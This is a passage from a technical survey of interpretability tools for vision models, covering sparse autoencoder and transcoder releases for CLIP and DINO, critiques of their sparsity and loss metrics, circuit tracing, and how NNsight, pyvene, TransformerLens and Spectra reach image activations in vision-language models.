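Prisma's collection of more than 80 dictionaries includes SAEs for every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO-B, and transcoders for every layer of CLIP. The file names on the project's Hugging Face account, Prisma-Multimodal, give most of the settings. For example, `vanilla-x64-layer-10-hook_mlp_out-l1-1e-05` is a plain ReLU SAE, 64 times as wide as the activation, for the MLP output of layer 10, with a sparsity penalty λ of 0.00001. The account also has several dictionaries trained on narrower image sets such as CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and Waterbirds, which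 shows birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

The saev group released models with its preprint, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Its main classification experiment, documented in saev's *Module contrib.classification*, uses an SAE for patches in the second-to-last layer of a CLIP ViT-B/16. CLIP-Scope, announced in *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders*, covers eight layers of the larger CLIP ViT-L/14. Each SAE in CLIP-Scope was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images.

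The most systematic later release is from *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng, ICML 2026). They trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images with five different Base-size encoders. Kim and colleagues said they would release their SAEs for a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, along with 6,600 hand-labelled features.

| Release | Encoder | Layers | Tokens | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma, ReLU | CLIP ViT-B/32 | all 12 | all 50 | 49,152 features |
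| Prisma, Top-K | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 11 and others | class token | 49,152 features, k = 64 at layer 11 |
| Prisma, patch dictionaries | named on each card | 0, 10, 11 and others | patches | ReLU and Top-K, for ImageNet, CelebA and Waterbirds |
| Prisma, transcoders | CLIP ViT-B/32 | all 12 | given in name or card | predict MLP outputs |
| Prisma, DINO | DINO-B | all 12 | given in name or card | SAEs |
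| saev | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 11th of 12 | patches | SAE, for ImageNet |
| CLIP-Scope | CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 8 | all 257 | 65,536 features, Top-K with k = 32 |
| ViSAEBench | five ViT-B encoders | given in the release | includes patches | 60 SAEs, for ImageNet |
| Kim and colleagues (announced) | ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 | all | includes patches | Top-K SAEs |

Smaller uploads include the Top-K and BatchTopK dictionaries from the thesis on bias in vision-language models. *MMDiff*, a 2026 release for the vision-language models PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE, is not included here because its SAEs were trained on the language model's residual stream, with image tokens excluded.

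Encoders with the same name can need different SAEs. CLIP-Scope's SAEs were trained on LAION's ViT-L/14. They will also run without an error on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, because its activations have the same shape, but their features will be meaningless there.

### Why Prisma's dictionaries use so many features

Prisma's ReLU SAEs for all CLIP tokens have an L0 of roughly 600 to 2,100, and most explain about 98 percent of the variance. For comparison, Prisma's developers cite SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small with an L0 of 12 to 74. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* puts the usual L0 for language model SAEs at 20 to 200.

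GPT-2 Small and CLIP ViT-B/32 both have residual streams of 768 numbers, so the difference doesn't come from the width of the activations. Some of Prisma's SAEs are dense compared with that width. One with an L0 of 2,100 uses almost three times as many numbers as the activation itself and still leaves an error. It is hard to call that description sparse, even though 2,100 is only 4 percent of the dictionary.

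The simplest explanation is a weak sparsity penalty. Another Prisma SAE, for patches at layer 10, has a name ending in `90.03951-72`. The two numbers appear to be its L0 and its percentage of explained variance. If so, this SAE uses about 90 features per patch, close to the range for language-model SAEs, but explains much less of the activation variance.

SAEs from another project show that image dictionaries can sometimes be sparse and accurate at once. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained them on DINOv2 and SigLIP with the same penalty throughout:

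| SAE | Features active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma, CLIP, all tokens | 600 to 2,100 | mostly 98% |
| Prisma, layer 10 patches (from the name) | 90 | 72% |
| Li, DINOv2 layer 6 | 552 | 89.5% |
| Li, SigLIP layer 11 | 223 | 90.4% |
| Li, DINOv2 layer 11 | 76 | 95.5% |

The last SAE is about as sparse as the densest one cited for GPT-2 Small. It comes from a different encoder than Prisma's, and its dictionary is half the width of Li's other two, so the table can't isolate the effect of the penalty. But it does show that images don't always need hundreds of features per token. A fair comparison with language would hold explained variance fixed and compare L0.

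Another possible explanation is that a patch contains more information than a word. A 32 by 32 patch starts as 3,072 colour values, while a GPT-2 token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If so, smaller patches should be easier to describe with a fixed number of features. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* provides some evidence for this. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its transcoders explained 94.5 percent of the variance in MLP outputs for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 90.0 percent for a ViT-B/32, with 128 active features per token. The study suggests patch size as the reason, but the two encoders also have different weights, and the gap seems too small to explain a tenfold difference in L0.

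Patches might also need more features because attention has added information about the rest of the image to them. If so, L0 should rise with depth. In Li's DINOv2 SAEs, it falls from 552 active features at layer 6 to 76 at layer 11, though the difference in dictionary width makes this weak evidence too.

Prisma's developers also point to sequence length. A full GPT-2 context has 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many as the 50 in a ViT-B/32 sequence. Dividing Prisma's L0 values by this ratio gives 29 to 103, which is much closer to the figures for language.

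The corrected figure isn't a useful measure of sparsity. L0 is already an average per token. Multiplying it by 50 gives the number of feature activations in an image, about 30,000 to 105,000, and dividing by 1,024 spreads them over as many positions as a full GPT-2 context. This compares one image with 1,024 tokens of text, as if they should contain the same amount of information. With a text of 128 tokens, GPT-2's L0 might barely change, but the ratio of text tokens to image tokens would fall from 20 to 2.6. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so the correction would make the same L0 four times as large for it as for a ViT-B/32. The correction also doesn't make any single token easier to interpret, because each patch still has 600 or more active features to explain.

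### A reconstruction that scores above 100 percent

Some of Prisma's reconstructions lower the model's loss. The clearest example is the Top-K SAE for the class token at layer 11. CLIP's loss is 6.7622 without the SAE, 6.7578 with the reconstruction in place, and 6.9086 with the activation set to zero. The cross-entropy recovered is therefore

(6.9086 − 6.7578) / (6.9086 − 6.7622) = 0.1508 / 0.1464 ≈ 103%

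The percentage looks impressive because its denominator is tiny. Measured by loss, the intact CLIP encoder is hardly better than a uniform guess over 1,000 classes, which has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.908. The encoder's typical probability for the correct class (the geometric mean) is 0.1157 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The reconstruction raises it to 0.1162 percent.

These probabilities don't fit CLIP's real performance, since models of this size choose the right ImageNet class for more than 60 percent of images. The calculation probably omitted CLIP's temperature, a learned factor of about 100 that normally multiplies the image-caption similarities before the softmax. Raw similarities differ by only a few tenths, so without this factor the softmax gives all 1,000 classes nearly the same probability.

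The loss with the activation set to zero supports this explanation. Only the final normalisation and projection follow layer 11, so with the activation zeroed, the encoder returns the same vector for every image. If the similarities had been multiplied by 100, that vector would strongly favour a few captions, and the loss would be well above 6.908. The reported loss is only 0.001 above that value, so the evaluation almost certainly used raw similarities.

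Without the temperature, the loss is roughly ln 1,000 minus the gap between the correct caption's similarity and the average similarity of all captions. It barely depends on whether the correct caption has the highest similarity. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct caption, "tabby cat", 0.29 to "tiger cat" and 0.15 to every other caption. A reconstruction changes the first two to 0.305 and 0.31. The loss without the temperature falls by 0.005, about as much as in Prisma's result, even though the model now wrongly picks "tiger cat". With the factor of 100, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.97.

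The reconstruction may still have improved CLIP's predictions. The SAE was trained on ImageNet images, so it may drop details that are unusual for ImageNet and irrelevant to the class. The earliest public SAE on a ViT also lowered CLIP's loss, in that case the contrastive loss used to train CLIP to match images with captions within a batch. One suggested explanation for that result is that reconstruction errors push similar ImageNet images slightly apart, making them easier to match. If so, the benefit should disappear on a more varied set of images. Accuracy on images from outside ImageNet would test both explanations better than the loss does.

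Prisma's DINO result is less affected by this scale problem. At layer 7, the reconstruction lowers the loss from 1.885 to 1.869, which raises the typical probability of the correct class from 15.2 to 15.4 percent. This drop of 0.016 is almost four times the drop for CLIP. It is only 0.3 percent of the gap between the original loss and the loss of a uniform guess, so a score based on that gap would be 100.3 percent. The CLIP score is higher mainly because CLIP's baseline is poor.

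A slightly lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers for DINO either. If the classifier attached to the encoder is overconfident, a reconstruction that makes its predictions less confident will lower the loss without changing which classes it predicts. Reporting accuracy alongside the loss would show whether the classifier also got more answers right.

*DB-KSVD* (2025), which compares a classical dictionary-learning algorithm with Top-K SAEs, uses explained variance instead of the loss for DINOv2. It also includes a probing test, which trains a small classifier for each ImageNet class using only the few features whose average activation differs most between that class and the others.

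### The encoder affects scores more than the SAE settings do

Explained variance can mislead too. Gohil and colleagues scored their 60 SAEs on seven measures and calculated how much of the variance in each came from the encoder and how much from the SAE's settings. The encoder accounted for over 90 percent on three measures and over 60 percent on five. The SAE's settings dominated only for reconstruction error.

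The difference was most obvious for the masked autoencoder. SAEs trained on its activations had features with no more spatial structure than expected by chance, in every configuration tested. With the other four encoders, features formed strongly structured regions in the image. Someone who tested a new SAE design only on a masked autoencoder might blame the design for a lack of structure that comes from the encoder.

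These percentages depend on which settings the study varied. A wider range of dictionary sizes or penalties would increase the share of variance due to the settings, and five encoders are a small sample. Even so, the result is a good reason not to compare Prisma's CLIP scores directly with its DINO scores, or either with scores for GPT-2.

Gohil and colleagues also found that reconstruction error and performance on downstream tasks diverged substantially across encoders. Monosemanticity, a measure of how similar the images that activate a feature are, also didn't predict how well the features supported fine-grained classification. For example, a feature might respond consistently to small brown birds but not help distinguish a wren from a sparrow.

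### Whether people can interpret the features

Kim and colleagues asked sixteen people with no expertise in the field to rate whether SAE features and ordinary neurons from the model were interpretable, and the researchers rated them too. The features and neurons were mixed together, with 640 examples per layer, and raters answered yes, maybe or no for each without being told which type it was. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer, with higher ratings in early and late layers than in the middle.

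Researchers often look only at the images that activate a feature most strongly. Kim and colleagues also showed the most active patch and class, which made sense of early-layer features that would otherwise look like noise. One feature in layer 0 detects an L-shaped corner, but only when the corner falls within a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

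Hand labels are slow to produce, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic method from language models. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes each part of an image on a grid.
2. For a given feature, a language model sees the captions and activation strengths from five highly activating images and proposes what the feature detects.
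3. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the feature's activation on each patch of ten new images, five highly activating and five random.
4. The correlation between predicted and true activations is the feature's score.

They checked the score in a user study, then compared it with common measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction, sparsity and monosemanticity. These measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. An SAE with a good L0 and explained variance may therefore have features that nobody can explain.

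The new score may be low for features such as a slight colour gradient or the left edge of an object, because the language model is given captions rather than pixels and the captions leave out such details. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the caption grid also affects the explanations. They argue for more tests with known answers, such as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, which compares features with concepts that people have marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes.

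Earlier evidence on the released dictionaries is more limited. CLIP-Scope's developers found layer 20 to be the most monosemantic in one automatic test, but they describe their analysis as preliminary. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on a broader range of image tasks and reports that their features are semantically meaningful and help models generalise to unfamiliar kinds of images.

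### A highlighted patch may not be the cause

Most viewers highlight the patches where a feature is active, and users name the feature after what they see there. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show how this can mislead users. One feature in a CLIP ViT-L/14, which they call "Despair", fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, but it is activated by spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image.

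To find the cause, they traced the feature's activation backwards through the SAE and the ViT, attributing a share of it to each input patch. They tested this by starting with a blank image and adding patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing the cause restored the feature's activation much faster than patches chosen by where the feature was active. The test is imperfect because a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the encoder's training data, but the conditions were the same for both methods.

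Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the few features that activated far from the cause of their activation fired only on the class token. The share of features that activated far from the cause peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. Because the sample was only 100 features and each judgement was subjective, the true share could easily be 8 or 20 percent. The trend fits the way attention moves information around the image, and it means that highlighted patches are a more reliable guide to what caused a feature to activate in early layers than in late ones.

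### Editing features and tracing circuits

A feature that people can name may still have no role in the model's predictions. The saev paper, *Interpretable and Testable Vision*, tests this by editing features. It reports that the same SAE supports edits to individual patches in both classification and segmentation, without retraining the ViT or the layers that perform the task. In the classification experiment, a simple classifier reads the class token after the last layer, and the SAE edits patches one layer earlier. The edit can therefore reach the class token through only one attention layer, and a change in the predicted label shows that the class token used the edited information.

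Kim and colleagues extended this from single features to circuits that run through the whole model. In their residual replacement model, each node is an SAE feature in the residual stream of one layer, and each edge estimates how much a feature u in one layer affects a feature d in the next:

I(u → d) = (gradient of the class score with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

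Here u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The search starts with the features in the last layer that matter most to the class score. It then moves back one layer at a time, keeping the features with the strongest edges to those already chosen. The method averages each feature's activation over all tokens, which makes the graph small enough to read but discards where in the image the feature was active.

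For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains features for green colour in the early layers, for round shapes by layer 6, and for round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and dominates the final prediction.

Kim and colleagues tested such circuits by measuring how much of the class score remained when the model kept only the circuit's features. They used 1,500 ImageNet images and averaged over circuits of different sizes. For the supervised ViT, circuits of SAE features retained 94.1 percent of the score, circuits of neurons 61.4 percent, and randomly chosen features 30.2 percent. The scores for DINOv2 and CLIP were 85.1 and 82.3 percent. Much of the gain came from correcting noisy gradients, since the ViT score was 74.2 percent without that correction.

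In a second test, removing the circuit lowered the ViT's score by 99.6 percent, but removing randomly chosen features also lowered it by 78.1 percent, so this result is less informative about the quality of the circuits. In a third test, ablating a circuit's features in one layer reduced its later features by 54.5 percent on average, compared with 35.6 percent for random circuits. The connections are therefore real, but the circuits leave out much of what drives each feature.

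The circuits were accurate enough for Kim and colleagues to correct a known fault in the ViT. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the model had learned to treat graffiti as evidence for a freight car. For each of seven classes with this kind of problem, they examined the circuit for one image, found the misleading feature and ablated it. The model became better at telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. A method that analyses every training image in the class scored 0.917.

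### Replacing MLPs with cross-layer transcoders

The residual replacement model skips over the attention layers and MLPs that create the features. Cross-layer transcoders try to account for the MLPs. The reconstructed MLP output of layer j is a sum of contributions from the sparse features z of that layer and every earlier one:

ŷ_j = z_1 W_(1→j) + z_2 W_(2→j) + … + z_j W_(j→j)

A feature from layer 2 can therefore contribute directly to the reconstruction at layer 9. Each allowed pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix, so a twelve-layer encoder needs 78. With 12,288 features per layer, the encoders and decoders contain about 850 million weights, nearly ten times as many as the ViT-B/32 itself.

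*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tested whether these reconstructions can replace CLIP's MLPs. Each replaced layer received its input from the replaced layers before it, so errors could build up. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 for a ViT-B/32, which scores 80.42 percent when unmodified.

| MLPs replaced | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
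|---|---|---|
| All 12, class token only | 80.46% | 80.86% |
| Last 2, all tokens | 80.74% | 80.58% |
| Last 5, all tokens | 80.02% | 80.44% |
| Last 9, all tokens | 76.54% | 75.36% |
| All 12, all tokens | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Replacing the class token's MLP outputs does not lower accuracy, but this is the easier test, because the patches keep their original MLPs and the class token can still collect information from them. A control that replaced the class token's MLP outputs with their averages would show how much of the accuracy depends on the transcoder. The gain from 80.42 to 80.86 percent is about 22 images if the test used the standard 5,000, which is too few to call an improvement.

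Replacing the MLPs for patches is much harder. The reconstructions explain about 90 percent of the variance on average, but replacing all twelve layers lowers accuracy by more than eleven percentage points. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to every later layer. The cross-layer design didn't help with this, since ordinary transcoders did slightly better in the hardest setting.

The cross-layer design adds a way to divide credit for an output among earlier layers. In a ViT-B/16, most of the credit for a patch's MLP output goes to the same layer, while credit for the class token is spread over many. The study tested these scores on the last MLP of the ViT-B/32 by removing layers' contributions. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring layer lowered accuracy from 80.54 to 74.94 percent, and keeping only the top four layers left it at 80.56 percent. The results are less clear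 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. Removing the top layer reduced accuracy from 61.31 to 59.68 percent, but keeping only the top four reduced it almost as much, to 59.96 percent. The study doesn't compare these results with removing or keeping randomly chosen layers, so it is hard to tell how good the ranking is.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features if they start from different random weights. A feature in a released dictionary may therefore reflect the SAE's training run more than the vision encoder.

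Researchers usually compare two SAEs by pairing features whose decoder directions are similar. Li tested whether paired features also have the same effect on the model. Let δ be the change in the encoder's output when one feature is ablated, and δ′ the change when its partner from the other SAE is ablated. A pair passes if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 pairs per setting.

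| Setting | L0 | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random, so the matches are far better than chance. Even so, most pairs failed in two of the three settings. One possible reason is that a feature in one SAE had split into several in the other, but combining features from the second SAE to reproduce the effect of a feature in the first barely increased the number of passes.

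The densest SAEs had the least repeatable features, so features in Prisma's dictionaries with an L0 of 600 or more may also be hard to reproduce. Density may not be the cause, because the settings also differ in encoder, layer and dictionary size. Li's SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images, repeated about 80 times each. Prisma's were trained on 1.28 million, and more varied data might make features more stable.

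Checking a feature this way requires a second SAE with a different random seed, but it may not require running the full model for every pair. Li found that comparing what two features add to the activations at their own layer predicted the result with at most 34 errors in 2,560 pairs. Comparing only their encoder and decoder directions gave up to 86 errors, because two features can have the same directions but activate on different parts of the image.

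Other researchers are trying to make the features more repeatable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) optimises the feature activations separately for each input instead of computing them with a trained encoder, and regularises training to keep the concepts consistent between seeds. Its experiments include CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and the language model Pythia-160M.

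## Image support in general intervention frameworks

Prisma is built for vision models. NNsight and pyvene depend very little on what a model processes, so they work on a ViT without converting it first. TransformerLens and Spectra handle images mainly inside vision-language models (VLMs), where a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. Some tools that accept images for VLMs give access to every block of the encoder, while others give access only to the language model.

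### NNsight runs the user's code inside the forward pass

NNsight keeps a model's original modules and lets the user write ordinary Python against them. For a ViT from timm, this pseudocode repeats the cat-dog edit:

```
vit = NNsight(timm_vit)

with vit.trace(dog_image):
    dog_z = vit.blocks[11].attn.proj.input[:, 0, 256:320].save()

with vit.trace(cat_image):
    vit.blocks[11].attn.proj.input[:, 0, 256:320] = dog_z
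    logits = vit.head.output.save()
```

NNsight captures the lines inside a `with` block, starts the model, and runs each line once the model has computed the value it needs. The `proj` layer combines the heads. Its input holds the outputs of all twelve side by side, 64 numbers each, so columns 256 to 319 belong to head 4. In Prisma, the same numbers are in `z[:, 0, 4, :]`.

The user needs no adapter or converted weights, but has to know that timm calls this layer `proj` and how timm arranges the heads. Names can also conflict. In Hugging Face's long-standing ViT code, each block has a submodule called `output`, which is also NNsight's name for a module's result. NNsight then provides the result as `nns_output` instead, so a user who types `output` gets the submodule rather than the residual stream.

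Recent versions can also access individual operations inside a module's code through an attribute called `source`. This lets users read attention patterns if the model computes them as a separate value. timm's fused attention doesn't, so the patterns can't be read when it is turned on.

The original names can change too. For Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba, a code sample in Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Spectra*) accesses the first language-model block at `model.layers[0]`, while TransformerLens looks for the language model under `model.language_model`. Hugging Face reorganised its VLMs between versions, which probably explains the difference. An NNsight script that uses the first path would need editing to work with the second.

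Prakash and colleagues describe NNsight as a common choice for text-to-image models and list diffusion models alongside language models as its focus. Neo and colleagues write that users report significant difficulty using it with VLMs, but their evidence is a single GitHub issue. The difficulty is plausible, since NNsight gives access to the language model's activations but doesn't identify which positions hold the image.

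### pyvene describes the intervention as data

pyvene, a library by Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford, separates the description of an intervention from the code that runs it. The user fills in a configuration with the layer, the component, the unit (such as a token position) and the type of change. pyvene then attaches the necessary hooks. In its vocabulary, the cat photograph is the "base" input and the dog photograph is the "source".

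This makes an experiment easy to save, share and repeat at every layer. The intervention can also have trainable parameters. For example, a user can train a rotation of the residual stream to find a few directions that encode one variable, then swap only the activations along those directions between images.

pyvene has tables of component names for particular architectures, mostly language models but also a few VLMs such as BLIP. For other models, the user gives the path of a module followed by `input` or `output`, so a timm ViT works this way too. The result is much like NNsight's access at module boundaries. NNsight is more convenient when the edit depends on a calculation made during the run, because the user can write that calculation in the same block.

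Neither library needs image-specific features to run these edits, so users have to locate patches themselves. In a standalone ViT, they can use the patch-indexing rules already described. In a VLM, the same patch has different indices at different stages of the model.

### Following a patch into the language model

According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.llava module*, LLaVA-1.5 feeds the output of a CLIP encoder to a LLaMA language model through a projector made of two linear layers with a GELU activation between them. The projector receives a 24 by 24 grid of patch vectors, without the class token. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it widens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096.

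The prompt needs 576 positions for the projected image vectors. The user writes one image marker, and the software replaces it with one copy per image token, as vLLM does in its LLaVA code. EasyDeL, a library for training and running models in JAX, lists 576 image positions and a marker ID of 32000 as LLaVA's defaults. The language model looks up an embedding for every token in the prompt, including the copies, then overwrites the copies' embeddings with the projected image vectors.

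If s tokens come before the image, the patch at row r and column c ends up at position

s + 24r + c

With five tokens before the image, the patch at row 3, column 4 is at position 77 in the encoder, 76 after the projector and 81 in the language model. A longer system prompt or left padding shifts the language model position further. The safest way to find it is to search the token IDs for the image marker instead of counting by hand.

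The table shows where TransformerLens and Spectra let a researcher read or change values along this route. NNsight and pyvene can reach the corresponding modules by their original paths.

| Stage in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Size for one image | TransformerLens 3 | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings | 577 × 1,024 | `hook_vision_embed` | none |
| Each CLIP block | 577 × 1,024 | residual stream, attention and MLP hooks | none |
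| Projector input | 576 × 1,024 | `hook_vision_proj_in` | none |
| Projector output | 576 × 4,096 | `hook_vision_proj_out` | none |
| Image positions entering the first language block | 576 × 4,096 | `blocks.0.hook_in` | `lm.blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |

Two hooks in this model are easy to misinterpret. The first is the language model's own `hook_embed`, which holds the same vector, the marker's embedding, at all 576 image positions. Editing it there has no effect because the image vectors then replace it.

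The other is `hook_vision_out`, at the end of the encoder. EasyDeL sets the vision feature layer to −2 by default, so LLaVA takes the output of the second-to-last encoder layer. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks, numbered 0 to 23, so the language model receives the output of block 22. The last block and its hooks still run, but ablating it shouldn't change the answer. A researcher who saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the encoder's late layers don't matter. Editing the projector's input avoids this problem.

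When the image comes before the question in a LLaVA prompt, the question doesn't affect the activations at the image positions, because the language model masks out later tokens.

### How far TransformerLens reaches into a VLM

TransformerLens 3 began with adapters for the LLaVA family and Gemma 3, and its developers have since added many more. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.clip_vision_encoder module* documents hooks at the input and output of each CLIP layer and around its attention and MLP. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3_multimodal module*, the Gemma 3 adapter also covers the medical model MedGemma.

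Other adapters leave the vision tower opaque. TransformerLens then wraps the whole encoder as one component, and a researcher can work with its output but gets no named hooks on its blocks. The commit log of TransformerLens shows how much the adapters differ:

| Model family | Vision tower | Connection to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Gemma 3 | block hooks | projector hooks |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 | block hooks | merger hooks |
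| Qwen3-VL | block hooks | merger hooks, including the extra DeepStack mergers |
| Mistral 3 | opaque | projector hooks |
| GLM-4V | opaque | patch merger wrapped as the projector |
| Florence-2, Llama 4 | opaque | opaque |
| Emu3 | image tokeniser not mapped | image codes enter as ordinary tokens |

Mistral 3's encoder, Pixtral, is opaque in TransformerLens because the library's CLIP and SigLIP wrappers don't fit its design. Pixtral rotates queries and keys by two-dimensional position and lets patches attend only to patches from the same image. Mistral 3's projector was also opaque at first, because it takes the image sizes as a second input and the existing wrapper accepted only one. The developers changed the wrapper to pass extra inputs through, which gave Mistral 3 the normal projector hooks.

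Emu3 turns an image into about 4,000 discrete codes and processes them like words, instead of using a vision tower of this kind. The adapter leaves out the tokeniser that produces the codes, so researchers can use TransformerLens hooks to study everything after that step but not to trace a code back to the pixels.

An opaque tower is still an ordinary PyTorch module inside the bridge, so a plain PyTorch hook can reach its blocks.

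Access to the language model's internals can also be limited. Qwen's VLMs encode time, height and width in separate parts of the rotary position embedding. TransformerLens's usual recomputation of attention would be correct for text but wrong for images, so the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL adapters use the Hugging Face attention code instead. In this mode, TransformerLens documents hooks at the attention layer's input and output, and the Hugging Face code runs between them, so users generally can't edit the attention scores.

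The adapter source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/supported_architectures/qwen3_5_multimodal.py* (2026) shows that Qwen3.5 has both full-attention and linear-attention layers, and that only the full-attention layers have the usual attention component. A study of which image patches each word attends to would therefore have gaps at the linear-attention layers, whatever library the researcher used.

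### DeepStack gives Qwen3-VL a second route for images

In LLaVA, all image information passes through the projector once, while Qwen3-VL has additional routes. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL* describes the model's DeepStack design as using features from several levels of the vision transformer. Extra mergers convert the output of earlier vision blocks to the language model's width and add it to the residual stream at the image positions in the first few language layers.

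The TransformerLens adapter has hooks on each of these mergers, and its tests check that every hook fires. A researcher can therefore set one merger's output to zero and measure the effect on the language model. The addition has no hook point because it happens in the Hugging Face code between two blocks.

In Qwen3-VL's first few language layers, DeepStack adds features to the residual stream at the image positions after each block, so one block's output differs from the next block's input. Subtracting the output from that input recovers the added features.

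Ablating the image vectors by zeroing them at the language model's input removes only the main route for image information, because DeepStack writes new image features into the same positions a layer later. To remove a patch completely, a researcher also has to zero it in the extra mergers' outputs.

### What the image tests cover

The documentation page for TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.multimodal` module describes tests that pass an image through a normal run, text generation and a cached run. The cached-run test checks the vision hooks only "if present", so a model that processes images can score 100 even if researchers can't look inside its vision encoder.

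The tests are still useful because text-only tests miss errors in image processing. The adapter for Idefics3 and SmolVLM matched the original's text output exactly but crashed on images. TransformerLens's version of layer normalisation returned the right numbers in a different memory layout. The next step rearranges image patches and couldn't process that layout. After a fix, SmolVLM passed.

Another failure occurred because Qwen's tokenisers have no start-of-text token. TransformerLens's fallback put an end-of-turn marker at the front of the prompt instead, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL generated nothing. The developers turned the fallback off. In a model that tolerated the extra token, the error would have been harder to notice, with every image position off by one.

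Some adapters have been tested more thoroughly than others. According to the log, the adapters for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-2B, tested with real weights, matched Hugging Face exactly on images. For Mistral 3, the developers tested a tiny model with random weights and left the 24-billion-parameter model to be tested on larger hardware. They skipped the image test for Llama 4 because the tiny model lacked the files that prepare images. It is worth comparing a less tested adapter with the original model on a few images before using it.

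### Spectra keeps track of image positions

Neo and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built Spectra for researchers who study the language-model half of a VLM, and presented it at ACL in July 2026. They argue that indexing causes much of the difficulty. Models resize images differently, merge different numbers of patches and put different markers around them, and an index that is off by one can ruin an experiment without an error message.

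They present existing tools as either text-only or unable to intervene. That was already out of date for TransformerLens, whose adapter list included LLaVA and Gemma 3 by May. The description fits VLM-Lens better. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes that toolkit as extracting intermediate outputs from any layer of 16 base VLMs and more than 30 variants. Neo and colleagues describe it as extracting only residual stream activations, but by either account it reads values and doesn't change them.

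Spectra supports Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM. Its `HookedVLM` class wraps the Hugging Face model and provides `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`. An adapter for each model family finds the right modules, and individual checkpoints can have their own overrides. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B shares its code with Qwen2.5-VL-7B but needs a different system prompt and extra special tokens.

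The functions for images are more distinctive:

- `get_image_token_range` finds where the image starts and ends in the text sequence.
- `process_image` returns the image as the model receives it, along with the patch size and grid.
- `correct_bbox` and `correct_seg` move a bounding box or an object outline to the matching place in the processed image.
- `patch_overview` draws the token grid over the picture.

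Box correction matters because the processor may crop an object out of the image. Suppose a processor shrinks an 800 by 600 photograph to 448 by 336 and then crops it to a 336-pixel square. A horizontal position x becomes 0.56x − 56. An object at x = 400 moves to 168, the centre, but an object at x = 50 moves to −28, outside the crop. Testing whether the model attends to that second object would be meaningless because the model never receives it. Spectra's method covers one scale and one offset per image, but not models that cut a large image into tiles.

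In a demonstration, Neo and colleagues replace the last row of image tokens in one run with the same row from another image. The replacement takes 50 lines of plain Hugging Face code or 22 with Spectra. Both versions calculate the row's position from the first image's grid and use it for both images, so they work only if the two grids match. The Spectra version also adds an offset to the image's start position. This works for Qwen2.5-VL, whose image tokens are contiguous, but could select the wrong tokens in SmolVLM, which puts row markers between them.

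Spectra's tests compare its cached activations with those that Hugging Face returns, and check that Spectra removes its hooks even when a run fails. Neo and colleagues timed Spectra on 300 images with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Plain runs took 24.0 seconds, compared with 24.6 for caching the residual stream and 25.6 for patching it. Caching attention patterns took 30.9 seconds, compared with 26.7 for Hugging Face's own option, because Spectra recalculates the patterns afterwards. Patching head outputs in every layer was the slowest of these operations, at 41.4 seconds, or about 0.14 seconds per image.

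All of Spectra's hook names start with `lm`, for language model. Neo and colleagues plan a parallel set for the vision encoder. They note that recent work has found readable features in the middle layers of vision encoders.

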